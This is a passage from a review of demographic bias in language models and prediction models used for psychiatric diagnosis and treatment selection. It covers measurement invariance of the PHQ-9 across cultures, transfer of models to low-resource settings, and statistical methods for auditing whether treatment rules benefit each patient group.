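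TechTarget gives examples of what the models recommended when the patient's race was stated. ChatGPT and NewMes-15 left medication out of a plan for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), though both included it when the case didn't mention race. Claude suggested guardianship, which gives another person legal authority over the patient's decisions, in depression cases. Gemini put more emphasis on cutting down alcohol in anxiety cases.

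These examples are worrying, but the study can't show how often such outputs occur. The raters scored only one output for each of the 120 combinations of ten cases, three versions and four models. ChatGPT might have left out the ADHD drug on some runs whatever the patient's race. No case had a White version either, so a model that reacted to any mention of race would look biased against Black patients. The raters compared the three versions to score them, and they probably knew which was which. Hiding the patient's race from them would have made their judgement more convincing.

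Pendse and colleagues (2025) used 97 psychiatric training cases and varied names, pronouns and descriptions to suggest 39 demographic groups. They studied GPT-4o, the most accurate of six models, in detail. It gave at least one correct diagnosis in 82.8% of cases, with no significant difference by race or ethnicity, but it also added incorrect diagnoses in 70.3%. It gave some diagnoses, including antisocial behaviour, only to patients of colour. This is weaker evidence of bias if those diagnoses were rare, because the pattern could then easily arise by chance. For example, if four fifths of the altered cases described patients of colour, a diagnosis given to three cases at random would go only to patients of colour about half the time.

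*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on 1,152 invented cases. Half described clear anorexia, and the models diagnosed it almost every time, whoever the patient was. In the other half, which were ambiguous, the models diagnosed depression in 24.8% of White patients, 62% of Black patients and 71% of Latino patients. Income had a much smaller effect, with the models diagnosing depression in 46.1% of poorer patients and 40.4% of richer ones.

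The paper describes Black patients as over six times more likely than White patients to get a depression diagnosis. That figure is an odds ratio, and the diagnosis was 2.5 times as common for Black patients. The difference also ran in opposite directions for men and women. None of the 720 outputs for White women gave a depression diagnosis, so about half of those for White men must have. In the paper's model, Black men have about half the odds of White men, which implies that roughly a third of Black men and 90% of Black women got the diagnosis.

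A gap between zero and 90% is hard to believe when the symptoms are identical and the models come from five developers. One published ambiguous case describes social withdrawal, flat mood, poor appetite and no preoccupation with weight, which reads much more like depression than anorexia. Yet no model diagnosed depression in a White woman. McCalla and colleagues report that the clinical text was the same for every group within each style of writing. They have published the cases, and someone should check that the text matches before relying on the size of the effect.

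Limiting the models to one diagnosis may also have exaggerated the bias. If a model gives depression and anorexia almost equal probability, a tiny shift in those probabilities can change its answer. A doctor who saw both diagnoses listed might barely notice the shift.

### Mental health assessments in emergency care

The largest audit, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), gave nine models 500 emergency department cases and asked about urgency, further tests, treatment and whether the patient needed a mental health assessment. The final version, published in 2025, used 1,000 cases with 32 social descriptions of each patient and analysed more than 1.7 million outputs.

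The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment when the patient was Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients. The bias was greatest for mental health assessments, which the models recommended six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for other groups, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. The rate for the other groups must therefore have been below about one in six.

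The large number of outputs makes chance an unlikely explanation for the results, but it doesn't make them more relevant to psychiatric prescribing, and the experiment didn't ask the models to choose a psychiatric drug. An assessment could help a patient whose depression would otherwise go unnoticed, but it could also lead staff to blame a physical symptom on mental illness. The experiment can't show which would happen more often.

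Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on a newer model, GPT-5, with 500 cases in *New Model, Old Risks?* and found no improvement. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in 100% of cases, whatever the patient's symptoms, compared with 41% to 73% for comparable groups with GPT-4o.

### Language models compared with clinicians

A biased model adds a new risk only if it makes care more unequal than clinicians already do. Wislocki (2025), in *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making*, gave the same written cases to 232 mental health professionals and four models. Wislocki varied the patient's history of trauma, not race or income. Clinicians sometimes give such a history too much weight and diagnose post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in someone with a different illness.

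One case described obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), and the other a substance use disorder. In some versions, the patient had later been in a serious car accident or been sexually assaulted, but had too few symptoms for a diagnosis of PTSD. Participants rated possible diagnoses and treatments from 1 to 7. The table gives average ratings for the OCD case. Unbiased ratings would be high in the first two rows and low in the last two.

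| Rating | Clinicians, accident | Models, accident | Clinicians, assault | Models, assault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCD diagnosis | 5.75 | 6.91 | 5.86 | 6.79 |
| OCD treatment | 5.69 | 7.00 | 5.12 | 6.91 |
| PTSD diagnosis | 4.41 | 4.17 | 5.78 | 5.65 |
| PTSD treatment | 3.92 | 3.51 | 4.96 | 4.89 |

The models were better than the clinicians at continuing to recognise OCD, but rated PTSD almost as highly. When the case included no trauma, the models' average ratings were about 1 for a PTSD diagnosis and between 2.45 and 4.00 for PTSD treatment. When they had to choose a single diagnosis, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were always right. Llama sometimes chose PTSD in the OCD case, but only when the case included a sexual assault.

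Wislocki concludes that the models were generally less biased than the clinicians, a fair conclusion for these cases. But the study ran each model 20 times on every set of cases, which is more like asking one clinician 20 times than asking 20 clinicians. The statistical tests therefore make the comparison look more certain than it is. All four models date from January 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them. The result also can't be extended to race, because a model could handle trauma better than clinicians and still offer Black patients worse treatment.

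### Newer models

Young and Matthews ran the most careful of the recent audits, although it concerned pain rather than psychiatric treatment. They tested 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Beam, which came out in October 2026. They identified each patient as a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman, either directly or through a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. With a less strict correction, six differences were significant, all favouring Black patients.

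On 50 cases written by a clinician, nearly all the differences in pain ratings were within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The opioid results were less precise, and a difference of up to 16 percentage points remained possible for some groups. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. For the same White man, one model recommended the higher opioid dose in 6% of responses and another in 93%.

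Audits in other areas did find effects. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* used dental X-rays to test GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini. Claude gave Black patients a worse prognosis, but GPT-5.4 did not. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), adding a demographic description changed 20.3% of answers to medical questions, though some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

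A model's fairness on one test does not reliably predict its fairness on another. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) scored models' fairness from 0 to 1, with 1 the fairest. GPT-4.1 scored 0.10 on one mental health task and 0.65 on another.

The results may conflict partly because social details matter more when the clinical facts leave room for doubt. McCalla and colleagues found almost no effect in clear cases, and in the pain study the models' estimates of pain severity depended largely on the case. If so, bias is likely in antidepressant choice, where several drugs may be reasonable for the same patient. However, the opioid decisions also left room for doubt and showed no detectable difference.

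### Gaps in the evidence

None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026, and nobody seems to have tested whether such a model changes its choice of psychiatric drug with the patient's race or income. Researchers do study language models for choosing psychiatric treatments. According to *Clinical decision support for bipolar depression using large language models*, one model came close to clinicians in recommending the next treatment for major depression but also made potentially harmful errors.

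*Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026) points out that most psychiatric audits use cases written the way a clinician would write them. Keeping the wording fixed while changing the patient's race isolates the effect of race, but it misses any bias that arises because groups describe their symptoms differently. *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (2026) compares accuracy between White and non-White people. A DeepSeek model's accuracy for anxiety was 63% in White people and 48% in non-White people. That gap could come from the model, from how people described their anxiety, or from errors in the diagnoses used to score the model.

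An audit could test the effect of wording directly by describing the same symptoms in African American English or Spanish. *Exploring biases related to the use of large language models* notes that most research on bias in these models uses only English. No one seems to have tested how current models choose psychiatric drugs when prompted in another language or dialect.

Telling a model to ignore race, or to check its answer for bias, would be an easy remedy if it worked, but nobody seems to have compared such prompts for psychiatric treatment. In the GPT-5 study, a corrective prompt reduced how often the model accepted a made-up medical detail from 65% to 7.67%, but this test did not measure demographic bias. A prompt to ignore race could also make care worse by hiding information that should affect it, such as a patient's experience of discrimination.

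Cost is unlikely to prevent these tests. Young and Matthews paid $14.68 for about 37,000 responses from commercial services. The strongest models cost more per response, but a useful audit of antidepressant choice would need far fewer responses.

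## Culturally distinct and low-resource settings

Most psychiatric models depend on patients' answers to questions about their symptoms, so a model used in a new culture can start from misleading data. Patients may describe the same illness in different terms, and a translated question may not mean quite the same thing as the original. In poor countries, a model may also recommend a suitable treatment that the clinic doesn't have.

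### How people describe distress

Shona speakers in Zimbabwe use the word *kufungisisa*, "thinking too much", for a kind of distress that has no exact psychiatric equivalent. *Kufungisisa (thinking too much)* (1995) reports that patients and care providers use it for both a cause and a symptom of illness. The term is strongly linked to non-psychotic mental illness in general, but not to depression or anxiety in particular, so it would do little to help a model distinguish between the two. Similar expressions exist in many places, and *“Thinking a Lot” Among the Khwe of South Africa* cites a count of more than 130 studies that mention one.

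The symptoms patients mention first can also differ from those they report when asked. According to *Depression in developing countries*, Zimbabweans with depression most often come to clinics complaining of problems such as headaches and fatigue, but most of them readily describe emotional symptoms when asked. A model that relied on clinic notes could miss their depression, while a questionnaire might pick it up. But a questionnaire covers only the symptoms its designers chose. *Cultural adaptation and psychometric properties of the 8-item Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-8)* describes three local syndromes in Madagascar, including one that resembles depression and grief, with many symptoms that are not in the American diagnostic criteria for depression.

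### Whether a questionnaire measures the same thing everywhere

The PHQ-9 asks how often a person has had each of nine symptoms of depression in the past two weeks. Each answer scores 0 to 3, for a total of up to 27, and 10 is a common cut-off for depression. The scale has measurement invariance if people from different groups who are equally ill get equal scores. In simplified form, statisticians model each answer as:

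answer = a + b × depression + error

Here a is the item's starting level and b is how steeply the answer rises with depression. Researchers fit this model in several groups at once and force more of it to be equal at each step:

1. Configural invariance: the same items belong together in every group.
2. Metric invariance: b is also equal.
3. Scalar (or strong) invariance: a is also equal, so researchers can compare average scores.
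4. Strict invariance: the size of the error is also equal.

Invariance fails at any step where the fit becomes much worse, commonly judged as a drop of more than 0.01 in the comparative fit index, on which 1 is a perfect fit. For example, if many people in one group work night shifts, they will score higher on the sleep item at every level of depression, and that item will fail the third step.

The PHQ-9 does well in most comparisons of ethnic groups within one country. Galenkamp, Stronks and colleagues (2017), in *Measurement invariance testing of the PHQ-9 in a multi-ethnic population in Europe*, tested it in 23,182 Amsterdam residents of Dutch, Surinamese, Ghanaian, Turkish or Moroccan origin, and it passed all four steps of the invariance testing. Harry, Sanchez and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the differential item functioning of PHQ-9 items*, compared seven racial and ethnic groups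 of American patients. Every item differed significantly between groups, but adding a patient's group to the model explained at most about one percentage point more of the variation in answers. *Cross-cultural validation of the German and Turkish versions of the PHQ-9* found bias between Germans and Turkish immigrants in items such as sleep and appetite, but no notable effect on total scores.

Comparisons across languages and countries are less reassuring. In *Are comparisons of mental disorders between Chinese and German students possible?*, Zhou, Xu and Rief (2020) found that the PHQ-9 reached scalar invariance only when they let some items differ, and a related scale of physical symptoms did not reach it even then. In *Using Measurement Invariance and Predictive Logistic Regression to Understand PHQ-9 Response Patterns*, Nandwani and Gryglewicz (2026) found that the PHQ-9 did not reach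 scalar invariance between English and Spanish speakers in American emergency departments, although the differences on each item were small.

Whether researchers conclude that a scale works the same way across groups can depend on how large a drop in fit they allow. In *Psychometric evaluation of PHQ–9 and GAD–7 among community health volunteers and nurses/midwives*, a Kenyan study, the fit index fell by 0.019 when researchers required equal starting levels in Kiswahili and English. They accepted this because their limit was 0.02, but the scale would have failed under the limit of 0.01 that Galenkamp and colleagues used.

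Good results for the PHQ-9 don't extend to other scales. *Racial/Ethnic Differences in Youth Depression Indicators* reports that 77% of the items on the most widely used children's depression scale were not equivalent across White, Black, Latino and Asian youths.

These tests can also miss bias when people in one group understate all nine symptoms to a similar degree, because their answers remain consistent with one another and the model treats the low scores as less depression. Only an independent assessment, such as a diagnostic interview, can reveal this bias. In Nepal, a PHQ-9 cutoff of 10 or more identified 94% of people with depression and correctly ruled out 80% of those without it, according to *Feasibility of Group Problem Management Plus (PM+) to improve mental health*. But only 42% of people who scored 10 or more had depression, because most of the people tested did not have it.

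### A shift of two points

Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one comes from a group whose starting scores are two points too low. A model lowers its predicted odds of remission by about 10% for each extra point on the starting score. The scores and forecasts in the table are invented.

| | Accurate score | Two points too low |
|---|---|---|
| Before treatment (a trial admits people at 10 or more) | 11, admitted | 9, turned away |
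| Predicted chance of remission | 40% | 45% |
| After treatment (remission is below 5) | 6, still ill | 4, in remission |

The shift changes the recommendation only if the model treats severity as an effect modifier. For example, a rule that recommends therapy below 15 points and a drug from 15 upwards would recommend therapy for a patient whose true score of 16 is recorded as 14. Measuring improvement as a percentage doesn't remove the shift. A true fall from 16 to 9 is 44%, below the usual 50% threshold for response, but the same patient's recorded fall from 14 to 7 meets it.

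The shift could also depend on the treatment. Talking therapy may teach people to notice and name low moods that they used to describe as headaches or tiredness. Their scores would then fall less than those of patients who improved just as much on tablets, and a model would underestimate the benefit of therapy for the groups that most often describe distress in physical terms.

### Recommendations that a clinic can't follow

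Ama's list of escitalopram, venlafaxine and bupropion would be of little use in many Kenyan health centres. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Interpersonal Therapy and Fluoxetine for Treating Depression and PTSD* (Olwanda, Mwai and colleagues, 2025) notes that the national supplier provides even fluoxetine, one of the most widely used antidepressants, to public facilities only at sub-county hospital level and above. In India, treatment guidelines for primary care cap fluoxetine at 40 mg a day, according to BiotechHunter's *OptimizeD Pilot Study*. If some patients in a model's training data needed higher doses to recover, the model would overestimate patients' chances of recovering on fluoxetine there.

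Therapists are also scarce. The Healthy Activity Program is an Indian therapy of six to eight sessions that helps people with depression return to rewarding activities. *Scaling up the task-sharing of psychological therapies* reports that two programmes asked each health worker to treat only two to four patients at a time, because they had other duties. A clinic with two such workers could treat about 30 patients a year. If a model recommended therapy for 100 patients, the clinic would have to choose which of them to treat.

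If therapy places are limited, it would be sensible to give them to the patients with the largest predicted advantage over the drug, but rationing makes the model's errors more harmful. Suppose therapy beats fluoxetine by 12 percentage points in a minority group and the model predicts only 6. The model would still be right to recommend therapy if places were unlimited, but with only 30, minority patients would lose places to others who stood to gain less.

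A fixed budget creates a similar conflict between patients' interests. In the Kenyan trial that Olwanda and colleagues analysed, psychotherapy cost about $43 a patient and fluoxetine about $21, so a clinic could treat two people with fluoxetine for the price of one course of psychotherapy. A model that compares only one patient's chances on each treatment does not account for the second person the clinic could treat.

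Some models need information that poor clinics can't collect. UC Irvine's *A new era of precision depression treatment* describes an American algorithm that uses functional MRI scans and cognitive tests to help choose antidepressants. *A Narrative Review of Ethical Issues in Precision Psychiatry* warns that groups without access to gene sequencing or advanced brain imaging may miss out on the benefits, and that models using smartphone data raise similar problems. For *Value drivers and barriers to the adoption of Precision Psychiatry*, Quijano, Rocha and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experts about Latin America. The experts named high costs, under-resourced services and a shortage of trained staff among the barriers to adoption. They also expected personalised treatment to use resources more efficiently, though the team had selected them partly for their involvement in the field.

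A variable with the same name can measure different things in different settings. In *Stigma, depression, and quality of life among people with pulmonary tuberculosis*, researchers in Nepal first asked patients whether they had "heart-mind problems", a local term for emotional distress. Anyone who said no got a PHQ-9 score of 0. The researchers also dropped the question about feeling like a failure, because it might upset people in places with no professional to help them. A model that treated these totals as ordinary PHQ-9 scores would underestimate some patients' depression. It might overestimate others', because tuberculosis itself causes fatigue and loss of appetite.

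When patients miss doses because a clinic has run out of fluoxetine or because they cannot afford it, their records can look as if the treatment failed. Weldemariam, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Socio-demographic and clinical predictors of medication adherence among psychiatric outpatients in Mozambique*, followed 803 patients at eight facilities and note that research on adherence is particularly sparse in low- and middle-income countries.

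### Models moved from one country to another

Few psychiatric prediction models use data from poor countries. *Clinical prediction models in psychiatry* reviewed 308 models, with samples from 50 countries, 46 of them high- or upper-middle-income. Only 27 of the models predicted response to treatment. Apart from the trial of the PETRUSHKA tool, which included sites in Brazil, no published study seems to have tested a rich country's treatment-selection model in a poorer country.

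The nearest equivalents are models that predict who will become ill. *Development and Validation of a Risk Model for Prediction of Hazardous Alcohol* tested a model of risky drinking from six European countries on patients of 78 doctors in Chile. *Predicting the risk of depression among adolescents in Nepal* (Brathwaite, Rocha and colleagues, 2020) tested a Brazilian model on 126 young people in Nepal, 55 of them former child soldiers. Although Brazil is a middle-income country rather than a rich one, the Nepal test illustrates most of the difficulties of transferring a model.

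Four of the model's 11 predictors were missing from the Nepali data. The team replaced skin colour with caste, and drug use did not help the model distinguish between people because nobody reported it. The model still ranked people about as well in Nepal (AUC 0.73, 95% interval 0.62 to 0.83) as in Brazil (0.71).

The imported model's probabilities were far too low because 19.8% of the Nepali group had depression at follow-up, compared with 3.1% in Brazil. Its Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, was 0.18, worse than the 0.16 that would have come from giving everyone the local average of 19.8%. When Brathwaite and colleagues adjusted the model to the local rate, the score improved to 0.14.

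The local rate may be wrong. It came from a questionnaire that had a specificity of 81% in an earlier Nepali validation. At that specificity, it would flag 19% of people even if none were depressed. The specificity was probably higher in this sample, because the team had excluded anyone with signs of depression in two earlier rounds. Even so, part of the adjustment may have fitted the model to the questionnaire's false positives.

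A larger trial, PRADA, is about to start in the UK, Pakistan and Ethiopia. The University of Oxford plans to recruit just over 2,100 adults, with recruitment in Pakistan and Ethiopia due to begin in early 2027. The trial will compare the PETRUSHKA tool with a version that adds genetic data. Every participant will get a personalised recommendation, so the trial can't show whether either version is better than ordinary care in those countries.

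### Treatment selection built locally

The most ambitious local project is OptimizeD, a trial in primary care in and around Bhopal, India. *Optimizing Treatment for Depression in Primary Care Using Psychotherapy Versus Antidepressant Medication* (Pozuelo, Lahiri and colleagues, 2025) describes how patients with a PHQ-9 score of at least 10 are randomly allocated to three months of either HAP or fluoxetine, with remission defined as a score below 5. The team will then use machine learning to look for a rule for choosing between the two treatments, based on clinical, psychological, cognitive, social and biological data. Sangath's *OptimizeD* reports that the trial has randomised 1,509 patients and runs until 2027. The team has not yet published a treatment rule.

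OptimizeD avoids several of the problems above because it compares two treatments that local clinics can provide and trains the model on the patients it is meant for. But even its 1,509 patients are few for finding effect modifiers. If a characteristic divides them in half and about half of all patients remit, the trial has roughly an even chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference in benefit between the two groups. For a minority that makes up a tenth of patients, the chance would be much lower. A rule developed in Bhopal would also need testing before clinics used it elsewhere in India.

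In Kenya, the SMART-DAPPER trial randomised people with depression, post-traumatic stress disorder or both to interpersonal psychotherapy or fluoxetine, both provided by non-specialists. Those who did not recover were randomised again to switch treatments or combine them. Veeva's *smart dapper* lists 2,162 participants and a plan to derive treatment algorithms by Q-learning. This method first estimates the best second treatment for each kind of patient, then finds the best first treatment assuming that the right second one will follow if needed.

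Those algorithms don't appear to have been published, but Olwanda and colleagues give results for 1,918 participants. They count 79% of patients as remitting on psychotherapy and 86% on fluoxetine. These rates are probably too high. In each group, the remitters and the patients who went on to a second treatment add up to the total, which leaves nobody who dropped out or stayed ill without further treatment. Some patients would also have recovered without treatment, and there was no untreated group to estimate how many.

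In *The Effect of Predicted Compliance With a Web-Based Intervention*, Benjet, Zainal and colleagues (2025) studied how to allocate coaches' time by randomising 1,319 Colombian and Mexican students with anxiety or depression to online therapy with weekly messages from a coach, the same therapy without coaching, or usual care. Coached students did better at three months. At 12 months, remission was about six percentage points higher in students given the therapy without coaching, but only among the 40% whom a model had predicted would keep using it.

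If that held up, universities could reserve their coaches for the other 60%. But the analysis was not part of the original plan, and a third of the students did not complete the 12-month questionnaire. The explanation is also weak, because although students without a coach used the programme twice as much after the first 12 weeks as those with one, the averages were only 0.4 and 0.2 minutes, apparently per week. *A randomized controlled trial of Internet-delivered guided and unguided cognitive behaviour therapy* describes a trial that will check whether similar patterns appear in UK students, a rare test of a Latin American finding in a richer country.

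The clearest local example in East Asia is the Taiwanese model built from insurance claims. It was trained on local prescribing, but Taiwan is not a low-resource setting, since its records are so complete.

### The cost of waiting

Requiring local evidence before anyone uses a model could leave patients with worse care than the model would have supported. According to Sangath, 83% of people in India who need mental health care don't get it. A nurse with no psychiatrist to consult also has more to gain from good advice than a psychiatrist does. UCSF's *SMART DAPPER* argues that because specialists are so scarce, reducing disability from depression and anxiety in poorer countries requires algorithms that help non-specialists choose treatments.

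The nurse may also be less able to recognise bad advice. Most of the unmet need is for any treatment at all. *Sustained effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of the Healthy Activity Programme* reports on a trial in India in which lay counsellors offered the programme to everyone in one arm, without using a model to select patients. Remission at 12 months was 1.36 times as common in that arm as with enhanced usual care alone.

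Suppose 170 of every 1,000 people with depression get treatment. A model that raised their remission rate by 5 points would add about 8 remissions. Giving another 100 people a treatment that raises remission by 15 points would add 15. A model is therefore a poor use of money that could train counsellors, unless it lets nurses start treating patients who would otherwise wait for a specialist.

In a clinic that has only fluoxetine and a counsellor, a model that only predicts recovery may be more useful than one that ranks antidepressants. It could identify patients who are likely to do badly on either treatment, so that the few available specialists can see them early. OptimizeD's investigators also plan to look for predictors of this kind.

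Delaying a tool harms patients if it works. In a service that treats 1,000 people a year, waiting two years for a tool that raises the remission rate by 5 points would mean 100 fewer remissions. Using a tool that lowers the rate by 5 points for those two years would lose the same number. A service that doesn't know whether its tool helps or harms could introduce it to clinics in a random order. Some patients would get it immediately, and comparing their clinics with those still waiting would show whether it helped.

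### Adapting a model with little data

A service can adapt an imported model, build its own or use a simple rule. The table gives rough data requirements, assuming an outcome rate of 20% in the second and third rows and 50% in the last.

| Approach | What it can correct | Local data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple screening or referral rule | Obvious mismatches with local language and services | A few hundred people with independent interviews |
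| Recalibration | Forecasts that are too high or too low overall | 100 patients to estimate the outcome rate to within 8 points, 400 for 4 points |
| Refitting a seven-predictor forecast | Predictors that matter more or less than elsewhere | 350 to 700 patients, at 10 to 20 cases per predictor |
| New treatment rule | Which patients benefit more from which treatment | About 3,100 randomised patients to detect a 10-point difference in benefit between two halves |

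Recalibration is the easiest way to adapt a model that already ranks patients well, as in Nepal and with the suicide models in the Apache data. A treatment-selection model needs a separate correction for each treatment, and the patients receiving each one also have to be comparable. If nurses gave therapy mostly to less severely ill patients, therapy would look better than it is. Even when done properly, recalibration adjusts the overall balance between two treatments but can't fix a model that wrongly predicts which patients need which treatment.

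Refitting a model on too few patients can make it look more accurate than it is. When Brathwaite and colleagues re-estimated the predictors' weights in Nepal, the AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.83. Their sample included only 25 young people with depression, so some of that improvement is probably due to overfitting.

Simple rules need the least data, but they still need checking. *Culture and mental health in Nepal* describes a proposal to ask about heart-mind problems and daily functioning first, and to give the PHQ-9 only to people who report both. The first step has a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 27%. If its errors were unrelated to those of the PHQ-9, adding this step would raise the share of positive results that are correct from 42% to about 48%, and about a quarter of patients could skip the full questionnaire. It would also raise the share of people with depression whom the clinic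 missed from 6% to 12%.

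## How to test whether recommended treatments benefit each group

Adapting a model to local patients can make its forecasts more accurate, but accurate forecasts don't show that its recommendations help anyone, because nobody sees how the same patient would have done on a different drug. Researchers can only compare sets of patients who took different drugs, and an audit for bias has to repeat that comparison within each patient group.

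### Accurate forecasts and wrong recommendations

Efthimiou, Hoogland and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice*, simulated 1,000 patients whose outcomes with and without treatment were both known, and fitted two models. The first explained more of the variation in outcomes than the second (33% compared with 26%), but much less of the variation in how much patients gained from treatment (32% compared with 95%), because it left out an important effect modifier.

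A similar problem appeared in a real trial of 1,032 depressed patients who had not recovered on sertraline and either added mirtazapine or switched to it. Two models predicted remission about equally well, with AUCs of 0.77 and 0.76. But patients for whom the first model predicted a larger advantage from switching tended to gain less from it.

Good calibration doesn't rule this out, even if an auditor checks each drug separately. In the invented example below, half the patients in the minority group are anxious. The model has learned how anxiety affects remission on drug B but gives everyone the same forecast for drug A.

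| Minority patients | A, predicted | A, actual | B, predicted | B, actual | Recommended | Better drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious | 40% | 50% | 45% | 45% | B | A |
| Not anxious | 40% | 30% | 35% | 35% | A | B |

Of the patients with a predicted 40% chance of remission on A, 40% remit, so the model is perfectly calibrated for both drugs. However, it recommends the wrong drug to everyone. Following its recommendations would give a remission rate of 37.5%, compared with 40% if the whole group received either drug. If anxiety made no difference to remission on A in the majority, the same forecasts would lead to the right drug for every majority patient.

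### The value of a treatment rule

A treatment rule is a function that assigns a treatment to each patient from his or her characteristics. Its value in a group is the average outcome the group would have if everyone received the treatment the rule recommends. Let d(X) be the treatment that rule d recommends for a patient with characteristics X, and let Y(a) be the patient's outcome on treatment a. Then the value in group g is:

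V(d, g) = average of Y(d(X)) over all patients in g

A randomised trial can supply an estimate because some patients happen to be assigned the drug that the rule would have recommended. Call these patients matched, and let π be the chance of that assignment. Among patients with the same characteristics, the matched ones are a random sample, so counting each of them as 1/π people makes them represent all the others:

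estimated V(d, g) = (sum of Y/π over matched patients in g) / (sum of 1/π over the same patients)

If the trial allocated two drugs equally, the weights cancel and the value is the remission rate among matched patients, meaning those who received the drug the model recommended. If the trial gave drug A to two thirds of patients and drug B to one third, a matched patient who received B counts twice as much as one who received A. The test must also use patients whose data wasn't used to train the model, or overfitting will make the rule look better than it is.

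Suppose a trial with equal allocation included 100 minority patients. Fifty got the drug the model would have recommended, and 20 of them (40%) remitted. Of the 50 who got the other drug, 19 (38%) remitted. The estimated gain is 2 points, with a standard error of √(0.40 × 0.60/50 + 0.38 × 0.62/50), or about 10 points. The 95% interval runs from 17 points of harm to 21 points of benefit, so the audit can't show whether the model helps or harms these patients. The audit would need about 2,900 patients from that minority to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 5 points.

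When a trial compares more treatments, fewer patients are matched, meaning they were assigned the treatment a rule recommends. *Performance guarantees for individualized treatment rules* (2011) used a trial that randomised people with chronic depression to the antidepressant nefazodone, a form of psychotherapy, or both. Two statistical methods applied to the same 656 patients produced one rule that recommended the combination to 614 of them and another that recommended it to 429. About a third of patients would match each rule, so a minority making up 10% of the trial would supply about 22 matched patients for testing each one.

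### Choosing a fair comparison

The 2-point gain compares following the model with doing the opposite, which no clinic would do. A better test compares following the model with giving everyone in the group the drug that works better for that group on average. A rule and its opposite together assign each patient both drugs once, so their average outcomes add up to the same total as the average outcomes of the two drugs. If G is the gain over doing the opposite and D is the better drug's average advantage over the other, the gain over giving everyone the better drug is (G − D)/2.

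In the mirtazapine trial, remission was 4.7 percentage points higher among patients who added the drug than among those who switched to it. Remission was 2.1 points higher when treatment followed the first model's recommendations than when it went against them, so following that model would have done about 1.3 points worse than adding mirtazapine for everyone. The second model did 0.5 points better than adding it for everyone, with an interval from −3.0 to 3.9. Driessen, Efthimiou and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a multivariable prediction model to support personalized selection*, plan to apply this standard to a model covering antidepressants and four types of psychotherapy. They will leave out one trial at a time and test the model on that trial's patients.

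If a treatment is scarce, a lottery is a better comparison. *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules* (Imai and Li, 2019) compares a rule with randomly giving the treatment to the same share of people. Suppose remission is 50% with therapy and 40% with fluoxetine, and a clinic has therapy places for 30% of its patients and gives the rest fluoxetine. A lottery would lead to 43% remission, so a model that chooses who gets therapy has to beat 43% to be worth using.

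### Calibration for benefit

Calibration for benefit is agreement between the predicted and actual difference between two treatments. Researchers usually estimate it in four steps:

1. For each patient in a randomised trial, subtract the predicted outcome on B from the predicted outcome on A.
2. Sort the patients by this difference and split them into bands.
3. Within each band, subtract the average outcome of patients who got B from that of patients who got A.
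4. Fit a line to the actual differences plotted against the predicted ones.

A line through the origin with a slope of 1 is ideal. A slope near zero means the model's predictions don't identify who would gain more from A. *Development and evaluating multimarker models for guiding treatment decisions* explains that errors matter most when the predicted difference is close to zero, because a small error there can change the recommendation.

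Splitting 100 minority patients into four bands leaves only about 12 on each drug in each band, so estimates of the actual differences would have standard errors of about 20 points. Fitting one regression to all patients, with a slope that can differ between groups, uses the data more efficiently but assumes that the relationship is a straight line.

A model can rank patients correctly by benefit and still be a poor guide to who should get treatment. In *Prediction of Treatment Benefit With Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression*, Schefft, Stuke and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 923 participants from two trials and tested it in three others. In all three, people with a higher predicted benefit tended to gain more from online therapy, although the intervals for this association were wide and included zero. The team calculated that withholding therapy from the quarter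 with the lowest predicted benefit would reduce average improvement by 0.25 to 2.01 points on the PHQ-9 compared with treating everyone, because even that quarter did better with therapy than without it.

The trials did not systematically record race or ethnicity, so the team could not check whether the model worked equally well across ethnic groups. It might not, because its main effect modifier was the starting PHQ-9 score, and each extra point added 0.16 points to the predicted benefit. If people in one group scored two points too low for their true severity, the model would underestimate their benefit by about a third of a point, and more of them would be in the quarter of patients who go without therapy.

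### Estimating value from health records

Few trials include 2,900 patients from one minority group, but health records might. But doctors chose the drugs that patients in those records received, so researchers have to estimate each patient's chance of getting the recommended drug.

Suppose a model recommends treatment A to 200 minority patients, half of them mildly ill and half severely ill. If all of them took A, 60% of the mildly ill and 20% of the severely ill would remit, so the value of the model's rule is a 40% remission rate. Doctors actually gave A to 20 of the mildly ill and 80 of the severely ill. Only 28% of these patients remitted, because most were severely ill. Weighting corrects this by counting each mildly ill patient on A as five people and each severely ill one as 1.25, which gives an estimate of 40%.

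Doubly robust estimation combines these weights with a model of the outcome. Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data*, average a score over the patients in a group. If m is a patient's predicted outcome on the recommended drug, the score is:

- m + (Y − m)/π for patients who got that drug
- m for everyone else

Suppose the outcome model wrongly predicts 50% remission for mildly ill patients on A, so its average forecast is 35%. Of the 20 mildly ill patients who took A, 12 remitted instead of the predicted 10. Each of the two extra remissions counts five times, and dividing the resulting ten by 200 patients raises the estimate by 5 points to the correct 40%. If the outcome model were right but the estimated chances of treatment were wrong, the prediction errors would average out to zero and the estimate would again be 40%, but the method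 fails if both models are wrong.

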